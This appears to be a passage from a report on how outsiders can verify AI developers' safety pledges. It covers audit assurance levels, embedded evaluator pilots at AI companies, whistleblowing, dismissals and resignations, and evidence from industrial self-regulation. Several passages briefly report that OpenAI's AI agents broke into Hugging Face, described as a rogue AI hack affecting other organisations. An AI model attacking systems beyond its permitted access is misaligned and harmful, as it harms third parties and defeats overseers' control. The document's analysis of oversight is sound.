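An AI developer can narrow an audit just as easily by offering only its best-known model. The developer may also have research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that a favourable finding about one system, even if true, can mislead anyone who applies it to the whole company. Readers should check what an audit excluded before they read its verdict.

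### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit took on trust. Each level gives the auditor more access than the one below. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, *limited assurance*, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system. They send it requests with its safety filters on and off, and see a small number of internal documents. They mostly accept the company's statements without checking them, and cannot detect undisclosed models or deliberate concealment. They might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. For the example pledge, auditors at this level could help show whether the safeguards work but would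 learn little about who had used the model before the safeguards passed.

AAL-2, *moderate assurance*, takes months at least. Auditors read full internal safety documents, samples of training logs and records of computing power, and they interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They can conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, which covers much of what the example pledge requires.

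At AAL-3, *high assurance*, auditors stay for years, can inspect the internals of every model and may examine any system or decision. Somebody other than the company pays them. They assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They can conclude that the company conducted no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

AAL-4, *very high assurance*, is for cases where a well-funded organisation, or a country, may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make short-notice visits, test hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The main remaining risk is that someone has invented a method of evasion that the checks' designers did not know about, or has broken well-studied cryptography. At this level, auditors could vouch for compliance with an international treaty.

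Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They gave three reasons for the delay:

- Auditors have no reliable way to establish that they have seen everything.
- A company can change a setting in moments, so auditors would have to monitor it continuously.
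- The information that would convince an outsider is often the information the company most needs to protect.

Cryptography may eventually ease the last problem. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but it still needs too much computing power to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have instead tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

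### Pilots in 2026

Several developers have let outsiders see much more this year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with four companies. METR began working inside Anthropic in October, and in November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would assess its models and safeguards. They include Apollo Research, which describes its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems and published its own account in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

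| Pilot | Length | What outsiders could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Four weeks | The best internal models, their unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them | Any company could withdraw without readers knowing |
| METR at Anthropic | Began in October | The private version of a Risk Report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact private information before publication |
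| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Access only for agreed questions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | One subject |

These pilots look closest to AAL-2. The OpenAI assessments are too short and too narrow for AAL-3, and METR's work at Anthropic is broader but only weeks old.

The four-company pilot was a weaker check because companies could leave without readers knowing. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR found and left. METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". It also wrote that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But no company could veto the final report, whereas companies had been able to veto some of METR's earlier work.

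METR's access at Anthropic showed how much a public document can leave out without being false. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Under Anthropic's policy, a plausible doubling in the pace of progress helps determine whether outside review becomes compulsory, so readers needed to know how close the company was to doubling.

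OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the company's pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but thought that the company seemed to be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI called the pilot a first phase, so later phases may go further. Comparing what an assessor can open with what an ordinary researcher at OpenAI can open would show how close the access comes to that pledge.

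### Inspectors who stay

An inspector with a desk in the building can see a decision as people make it and ask about it the same day. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges, who quotes the proposal, rejected the comparison because METR lacks a bank regulator's authority.

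The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants. Its rules require operators to give them office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. An AI company could copy all of these terms in a contract, and the ban on warnings would place almost no burden on it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version called Whole-Lab Inspection. The United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies to verify an agreed slowdown. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of computing power, but could not change anything. The proposal relies on the extensive records AI companies already keep of their work,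 so governments would not have to wait for new technology.

The plan would make it hard to hide a forbidden project in a building full of inspectors, but it does less to expose one elsewhere, which was part of the problem in Iraq. AI Frontiers proposes counting chips from the manufacturers' production and sales records and comparing the total with what each country has declared. Satellite images and electricity use would be a further check. These methods could expose a large hidden data centre, but a small one might fall within the count's margin of error.

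Inspectors would also have far more material than they could read. AI Frontiers suggests they could search it with the company's own AI agents or with trusted outside ones. Only the outside agents would satisfy the rule drawn from the Wirecard case, because a company with something to hide could alter its own agents, and one of those agents might itself be under investigation.

### The case for confidentiality

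Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic says some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators much more than it shows the public and let the evaluators publish their conclusions.

Each new organisation with access gives attackers another place to steal from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it described both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

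These reasons justify controlling how a checker sees the evidence, but they seldom justify withholding it altogether. An auditor can read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, using the company's equipment, and take nothing away. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limits which of its own staff know what. Similarly, the Additional Protocol lets a state protect commercial secrets during a nuclear inspection, for example by covering equipment, provided that inspectors can still establish whether any undeclared nuclear work is going on.

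AI Frontiers replies more bluntly that trade secrets leak anyway. Employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. This weakens the objection to letting a rival government's inspectors in, since that government may already have the secrets. The argument is less persuasive when the worry is criminals, who have fewer spies and could do a lot of damage with a description of how to get past a safeguard.

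Publication is a harder problem than access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

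That right of disclosure is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less. Some companies also want control over smaller things. METR (2025) had to remove a comparison between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential. Apollo's terms are better in one respect, since OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If a company refuses to show evidence even to the auditor, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor follow the approach of financial auditing and draw an adverse conclusion unless the company can justify the refusal.

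In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that private review is not enough even when it works well. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young, and companies rarely make claims about this risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot challenge the auditor's judgement or develop better standards. METR's experience at Anthropic supports her argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. A second opinion would have been useful, but most people who could have given one were not allowed to see the evidence.

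Her argument has less force on questions of fact. Whether an engineer used the model before 10 April has a definite answer. For the example pledge, the auditor could therefore read the full logs on the developer's premises and publish only the result, the size of the sample and a list of everything it asked for but did not get. Whether the safeguards are good enough is a matter of judgement, so the developer should publish as much of the evidence about them as it safely can.

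## Learning from employees and other outsiders

Employees, journalists, customers and others whose job is not to check a company expose a good deal of the misconduct that audits miss. An auditor can ask only for records it knows about or thinks to look for, whereas an engineer who watched a colleague run a forbidden model already knows what happened. Employees are not quite an external check, though, because the company controls their pay and sometimes what they may say.

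### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined who exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exposed far fewer than their official roles would suggest. In an early draft of the paper, employees accounted for 19% of the cases, industry regulators for 16%, auditors and the media for 14% each, and the SEC for 6%. These shares cover only frauds that became public, so they leave out any that auditors deterred or stopped early.

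Employees often have the best information but little reason to share it. Business Ethics (2010) quotes a draft study's conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The main exception was fraud against the government, where American law lets people who bring evidence keep part of the money recovered. The study found that such rewards affected detection without increasing frivolous suits. An employee who reveals that an AI developer broke a voluntary pledge can seldom expect a reward.

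The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has more recent figures from a survey of the investigators it certifies. Its 2026 report covers 2,402 fraud cases from 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, according to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Employee tips therefore exposed about a quarter of the cases.

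The sample contains only detected frauds that a certified examiner investigated. Most were committed against the employer, such as theft, and employers want to hear about those. An employee who reports that the company has broken its own pledge may be reporting the people who run it.

### How much stays hidden

The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave researchers a way to estimate how many frauds go unexposed, which a count of exposed frauds can't show. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who examined their books closely, and regulators, investors and journalists were also suspicious of them. Other companies didn't get this extra scrutiny.

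Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared former Andersen clients with other companies in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*. They counted a company as an Andersen client if Andersen had signed one of its financial reports in 2001. They included only frauds that began before 30 November that year, so the later scrutiny could reveal these frauds but could not have prevented them from starting. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck said that the former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as the others.

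Suppose the extra scrutiny exposes fraud at 9 of every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 3 of every 100 other companies. If the two groups were equally honest beforehand, at least 9 of every 100 other companies were committing fraud, and ordinary scrutiny missed at least 6 of them. Both figures could be higher, since the extra scrutiny may also have missed some fraud.

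The estimate is valid only if the two groups were equally honest. If Andersen had attracted dishonest clients or been unusually lax with them, part of the threefold difference would reflect more fraud among its clients, and other companies would be hiding less fraud than estimated.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that ordinary scrutiny detects only about a third of corporate frauds, and that an average of 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year (95% confidence interval: 7% to 14%). On those figures, about 3 of every 100 companies are caught, and 7 of the other 97 commit fraud undetected. A clean public record should therefore lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a company is committing fraud only from 10% to about 7%.

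Breaches of AI safety pledges may be easier or harder to hide than securities fraud, but in both cases a scandal can prompt a search that finds more. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its agents' recent activity and began notifying other organisations they had affected.

### Testing a hotline

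Many companies run a hotline for employees to report misconduct. The simplest way to test one is to report something. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, did this by sending four different inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms. According to ProMarket, about a fifth of the firms had obstacles to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. An auditor who only checked that the firms had a hotline would have missed these obstacles.

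A checker could test an AI developer in the same way by submitting a report that someone used the new model before the safeguards passed. The report should name no real employee, and one board member should know about the test in advance, so that nobody innocent is investigated. The checker would record whether the report arrived, how long a reply took, and whether anyone asked a question that could lead to the evidence, such as which computer the person had used. The checker would also record who received the report, because a hotline that goes to the head of the product team is not much use to someone who wants to report that person.

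A prompt reply to a report doesn't prove that the company would act on it. To find out whether it does act, the checker needs to follow a sample of real reports through to their outcomes. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, tested reporting systems in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. Such a system may make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

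### When an empty log is a bad sign

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. The companies with the most reports faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) interpreted a high number of reports as a sign that managers were trying to deal with problems early.

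The study does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. The data also came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems and would like companies to use them more. Even so, the link makes it hard to treat a low number of reports as good news. In an article that NAVEX Global (2018) republished, Stubben and Welch wrote that many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

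An empty hotline log is more suspicious at a larger company. If similar companies receive an average of one report a year for every 100 employees, and reports arrive independently, a developer with 300 employees would expect three reports a year and have about a 5% chance of receiving none. With 1,000 employees, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000, and the more likely explanation is that staff don't know about the hotline or don't trust it.

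This reasoning applies to the whole log, including complaints about expenses and rude managers. Having no reports about a particular pledge is normal if nobody has broken it. The count also becomes less useful once a company knows that checkers favour a high one, because the company can encourage trivial complaints or log routine questions as reports.

### What OpenAI's former employees could not say

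In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

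Until then, outsiders could have taken the silence of OpenAI's former employees as a sign that they had little to complain about. The secrecy clause made this mistake hard to avoid, because it kept outsiders from knowing that OpenAI had asked for the silence. A checker should therefore ask for blank copies of a company's exit and severance agreements before drawing conclusions from what former staff do or don't say.

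When a company drops its ban on criticism, former employees still have a duty to keep its secrets. One may be free to call the company reckless but not to describe the memo that convinced her. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. They may have had no more details, or the agreements may have prevented them from sharing them.

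### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 now limits such agreements. A developer of frontier models may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. These employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. Since the law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, these employees can report a developer for breaking its framework without having to show that anyone was in danger.

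Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, although an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. From 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual, anonymised summary of the reports that employees make to the state.

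SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes ordinary code and sees a breach may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports only if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

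The example pledge could fill both gaps. It could let anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, report a suspected breach to the outside testing team or the custodian of the logs, and forbid any contract that prohibits such reports. Every year, the custodian could test the channel as Soltes did and publish the number of reports received.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR. Korbak said publicly that OpenAI gave him one reason, how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside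 evaluation group. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR.

Wang's case shows that two accounts can agree on an event but disagree about what it means. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three wrote that she had received access to an executive's email for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is right, OpenAI may have been looking for a reason to dismiss her, but OpenAI maintains that there was more to it, in which case the letter leaves out the part that matters.

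The policy on outside contacts that was in force while Korbak was talking to METR could help narrow the dispute. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation, while the company says the policies were clear. It would also help to know whether OpenAI dismissed other people who had done the same things.

The dismissals may keep other employees quiet, whichever account of them is true. Korbak and colleagues said their former co-workers were now unsure what they could safely do, and asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside organisations. Until OpenAI does, an evaluator inside the company should be slower to treat an employee's silence as agreement.

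### What a resignation can show

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He was a researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake.

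Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal post that Coxon was right about the danger. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years there. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his essay in The Atlantic, in which he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that the problem was its culture, not a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied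 that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

People who resign like this are unusual, which limits what outsiders can learn about a company from a single resignation. For example, two developers might each have 1,000 employees, of whom 20 at the careful developer and 200 at the careless one think the leaders are reckless. If each of those employees has a 10% chance of resigning in public, the careful developer still has an 88% chance of at least one public resignation, so a single departure barely distinguishes the two. The number of departures is more informative, since the expected number is about 2 at the careful developer and 20 at the careless one, but it can mislead because friends who influence one another may leave together.

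More employees will sign a petition than quit, because signing is easier. According to the fired researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed an open letter in favour of pacing AI development. That is better evidence of what staff think than one resignation, but it doesn't show that the company broke a promise.

People who leave also know only part of what happened. Coxon would have seen how hard Anthropic was pushing its training, but perhaps not what its leaders had decided about safeguards. His knowledge of OpenAI was older, and Robinson was better placed to judge launches. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed an earlier wave of departures with Fortune (2024), but he could not speak for everyone who had left and only suspected that they shared his reasons.

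Equity usually gives employees and former employees a reason to protect the company's reputation, so their criticism deserves more weight than their reassurance. In Hubinger's post, the admission that Anthropic had no plan is stronger evidence than the belief that it was trying its best. Someone who leaves to join a rival has a reason to criticise the company, but Coxon said he was quitting the industry altogether, which makes that motive less likely in his case.

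A checker still couldn't confirm "gambling" or "broken culture" from a log. Robinson's complaint about haste comes closest to something they could confirm, because they could compare the dates on which OpenAI finished its tests, completed each safety report and launched the model. If the reports were complete and on time but nobody had time to act on them, the company would have a means–ends gap.

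An employee's complaint can show outsiders which records to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. His complaint didn't show how large the shortfall was. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2%. If that figure is right, OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of what it had promised. Its records of computing use could confirm this.

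## Making a failed check have consequences

Even if OpenAI's records had confirmed that its safety team received a tenth of the promised computing power, the company wouldn't have had to supply the rest, because the promise was voluntary and carried no penalty. Finding a breach does more to change conduct when somebody can respond with a fine, closer inspection or an order to withdraw a product. American factories offer some of the best evidence on when promises change conduct, because many must report their toxic releases whether or not they have promised anything.

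### Factories that agreed to police themselves

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives the penalty when a facility promptly reports its own violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. In return, the facility has to keep auditing its own compliance. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under it between 1997 and 2003, committing themselves to self-policing that the EPA could not easily observe.

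In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which commitments to self-regulate led to better compliance. Their data covered industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main US federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

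A companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), measured the size of the improvement. It matched 688 facilities that had reported their own violations with others in the same industry that had not, but that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Toffel and Short then counted toxic releases caused by abnormal events, such as a ruptured tank, which regular auditing should help prevent. After a facility reported itself, these releases fell by 20% relative to the matched group, or by about 0.35 a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7.

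Nearly all of the improvement came from facilities that already had clean records:

| Change relative to matched facilities | Clean record | Past violations |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal releases | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, which could be chance |
| Inspections | 23% fewer | No clear change |

Regulators therefore relaxed their scrutiny of the facilities that had improved and kept watching the others. In the final version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) also concluded that self-reporting firms had improved enough to justify the lighter enforcement.

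Matching can't rule out every other explanation. A company that had just hired a better environmental manager might both report an old violation and spill less afterwards. The facilities also reported their own releases, but a plant that has started auditing itself properly would probably notice more spills, so the measured improvement would be smaller than the real one. For someone judging an AI developer, the difference between the two columns matters most. A new pledge from a company that has broken earlier ones is a poor reason to check it less.

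### Why a threat can backfire

Close surveillance was linked to more follow-through and explicit threats to less, although both are forms of pressure. Short and Toffel explain the difference through normative motivations, meaning an organisation's sense that it ought to comply. They argue that some enforcement tools support this motivation and others undermine it.

A regulator might give a company 60 days to promise regular audits or face prosecution. Signing removes the threat, and managers may then regard the matter as closed. Staff who had wanted to run thorough audits may find that the company now thinks it met its obligation by signing. Routine inspections, by contrast, continue after a company signs a promise.

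Selection could produce the same pattern. A company that volunteers without a threat probably wanted to improve anyway, while a threat also draws promises from companies that did not. The threat would then make the average promise less reliable without reducing any company's motivation. Either way, a pledge that a developer makes under threat of a new law needs more checking than one it makes unprompted.

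Removing the threat of penalties isn't enough if nobody is monitoring compliance. The White House accord relies on auditors that the companies hire, so it provides little of the surveillance that was associated with factories following through on their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace enforcement that deters violations.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no sanctions. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

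*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but could choose by how much, and might comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association required no outside verification. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

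King and Lenox used records from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for a plant of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole began to improve faster, but members kept improving at their old pace.

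The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. When King and Lenox used a method that relies on companies joining or leaving the programme, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, so this method had few cases to draw on. Over the longer period from 1988 to 2001, the programme appears to have raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

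The main evidence in the programme's favour comes from accident rates. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year. The results may differ from those for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. A code with no sanctions may be enough to spread good practices that companies already have reason to adopt.

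The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation without reducing members' emissions. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major crisis, and that this harm shrank after the industry set up its new institution.

In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found that this had no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. The studies would probably have detected a large improvement, though neither proves that the effect was zero. The certifiers examined management systems, so a company could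 pass without cutting its emissions. Certification could therefore close a policy–practice gap, by getting companies to follow their stated policies, even if those policies did little to reduce emissions (a means–ends gap).

The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body had a stronger sanction available. It didn't need the power to close a plant itself, because it could give its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which could conduct its own inspection and order a shutdown. King and Lenox report that the body did this twice, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case.

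### When looking compliant is the cheapest choice

Economic theory can explain why a programme like Responsible Care might persist without anyone intending to deceive. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) mathematically models an AI vendor, a customer and a regulator. In the outcome it calls "proxy compliance", the vendor meets the visible standard but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

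In the model, the vendor first chooses how auditable to make its product and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys only if auditability reaches a fixed minimum, such as a documentation requirement, and then decides how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring costs money and is worth it only if the customer can use the evidence, for example by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. The harder it is to switch vendors, the less useful the evidence becomes. If harm occurs and there is usable evidence, the regulator penalises the vendor.

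The vendor always stops at the minimum level of auditability. Anything beyond it costs more, wins no extra customers and makes a penalty more likely. Its spending on prevention depends on the penalty it expects:

prevention = (size of penalty ÷ cost of prevention) × (exposure through ordinary monitoring + exposure through independent audits)

Burnat and Davidson work through an example in which harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing.

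| Setting | Vendor's auditability | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | The minimum | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | The minimum | 27% |
| Switching is easier, with strong independent audits | The minimum | 0% |

The middle column is the same in every row, so an assessor who looked only at the vendor's documentation could not tell a 37% risk from no risk.

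Independent audits account for most of the effect in the last row. That row assumes audit exposure of 1 on the model's scale, and in this example 0.42 would be enough to remove the harm, however hard it was to switch. But audits multiply the penalty, so they can't replace it. Halving the penalty would double the total exposure needed, from 0.6 to 1.2. If exposure means the chance of being caught, it can't go above 1, so no amount of auditing would then be enough.

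Two other policies can increase prevention. A duty to report incidents gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the customer, although a narrow duty helps little. Liability tied to the harm itself works even when the vendor controls most of the evidence about its own conduct. Making it easier for customers to switch vendors is less promising for the dangers that safety pledges usually address. If a stranger uses a model to attack a hospital, the vendor's other customers lose nothing, so they have little reason to monitor for that risk, even if they could easily leave.

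The numbers are illustrative, and the model omits a lot. One vendor makes one decision, and everyone knows how large the risk is. The vendor cares only about profit and has no reputation to protect. More pressure therefore always produces more prevention, and threats cannot backfire in the way Short and Toffel describe. The model is best read as a description of how an organisation motivated only by money would behave.

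### How likely does detection have to be?

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty such an organisation would need to face. Suppose a developer would gain *g* by breaking its pledge. If it is caught, it loses that gain and pays a fine *F*. With a chance of detection *p*, its expected profit from breaking the pledge is:

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F*

Keeping the pledge pays at least as well as breaking it only if this is zero or less, so *p* must be at least *g* ÷ (*g* + *F*). With a gain of $50 million and a fine of $1 million, that is 50 ÷ 51, or about 98%.

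| Fine, if the gain is $50 million | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 98% |
| $10 million | 83% |
| $50 million | 50% |
| $450 million | 10% |

The chance of "detection" here has to be the chance that a breach leads to a fine. If an auditor has a 76% chance of finding a breach and the authorities act on half of what auditors find, that chance is 38%, and the fine would have to be about $82 million.

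The formula also assumes that the developer loses the whole gain when it is caught. That may be wrong for an early release, which can win customers who stay after the authorities step in. If the developer keeps everything it gained, the fine must be at least *g* ÷ *p* to deter it. Even if detection were certain, that would be $50 million. An order to stop using or selling the model may matter more than the fine.

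Real companies have reasons besides fines to keep their word. If exposure would also cost the developer $100 million in lost business, a 33% chance of detection is enough for a $1 million fine to deter it from breaking the pledge. But the fine then adds very little to the deterrent, and a company whose customers don't care about the pledge would have almost nothing to fear.

### What an AI developer risks today

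Under SB 53, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue even for the smallest of them. A court could find several violations in one episode, but the penalty clause does not specify how to count them. If each day of forbidden use were a separate violation, the penalty for a month could reach $30 million.

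California had announced no SB 53 penalty by early December 2026, and the attorney general's November suit against OpenAI relied on older laws. The state's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that found 20,000 violations could impose $50 million. The suit also seeks an injunction, which could take away any gain from the violations, in addition to a fine.

The absence of penalties is weak evidence of how well developers are complying, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The state will not publish its first anonymised totals of reported safety incidents until 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The reporting duty also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought that was a mistake.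 OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

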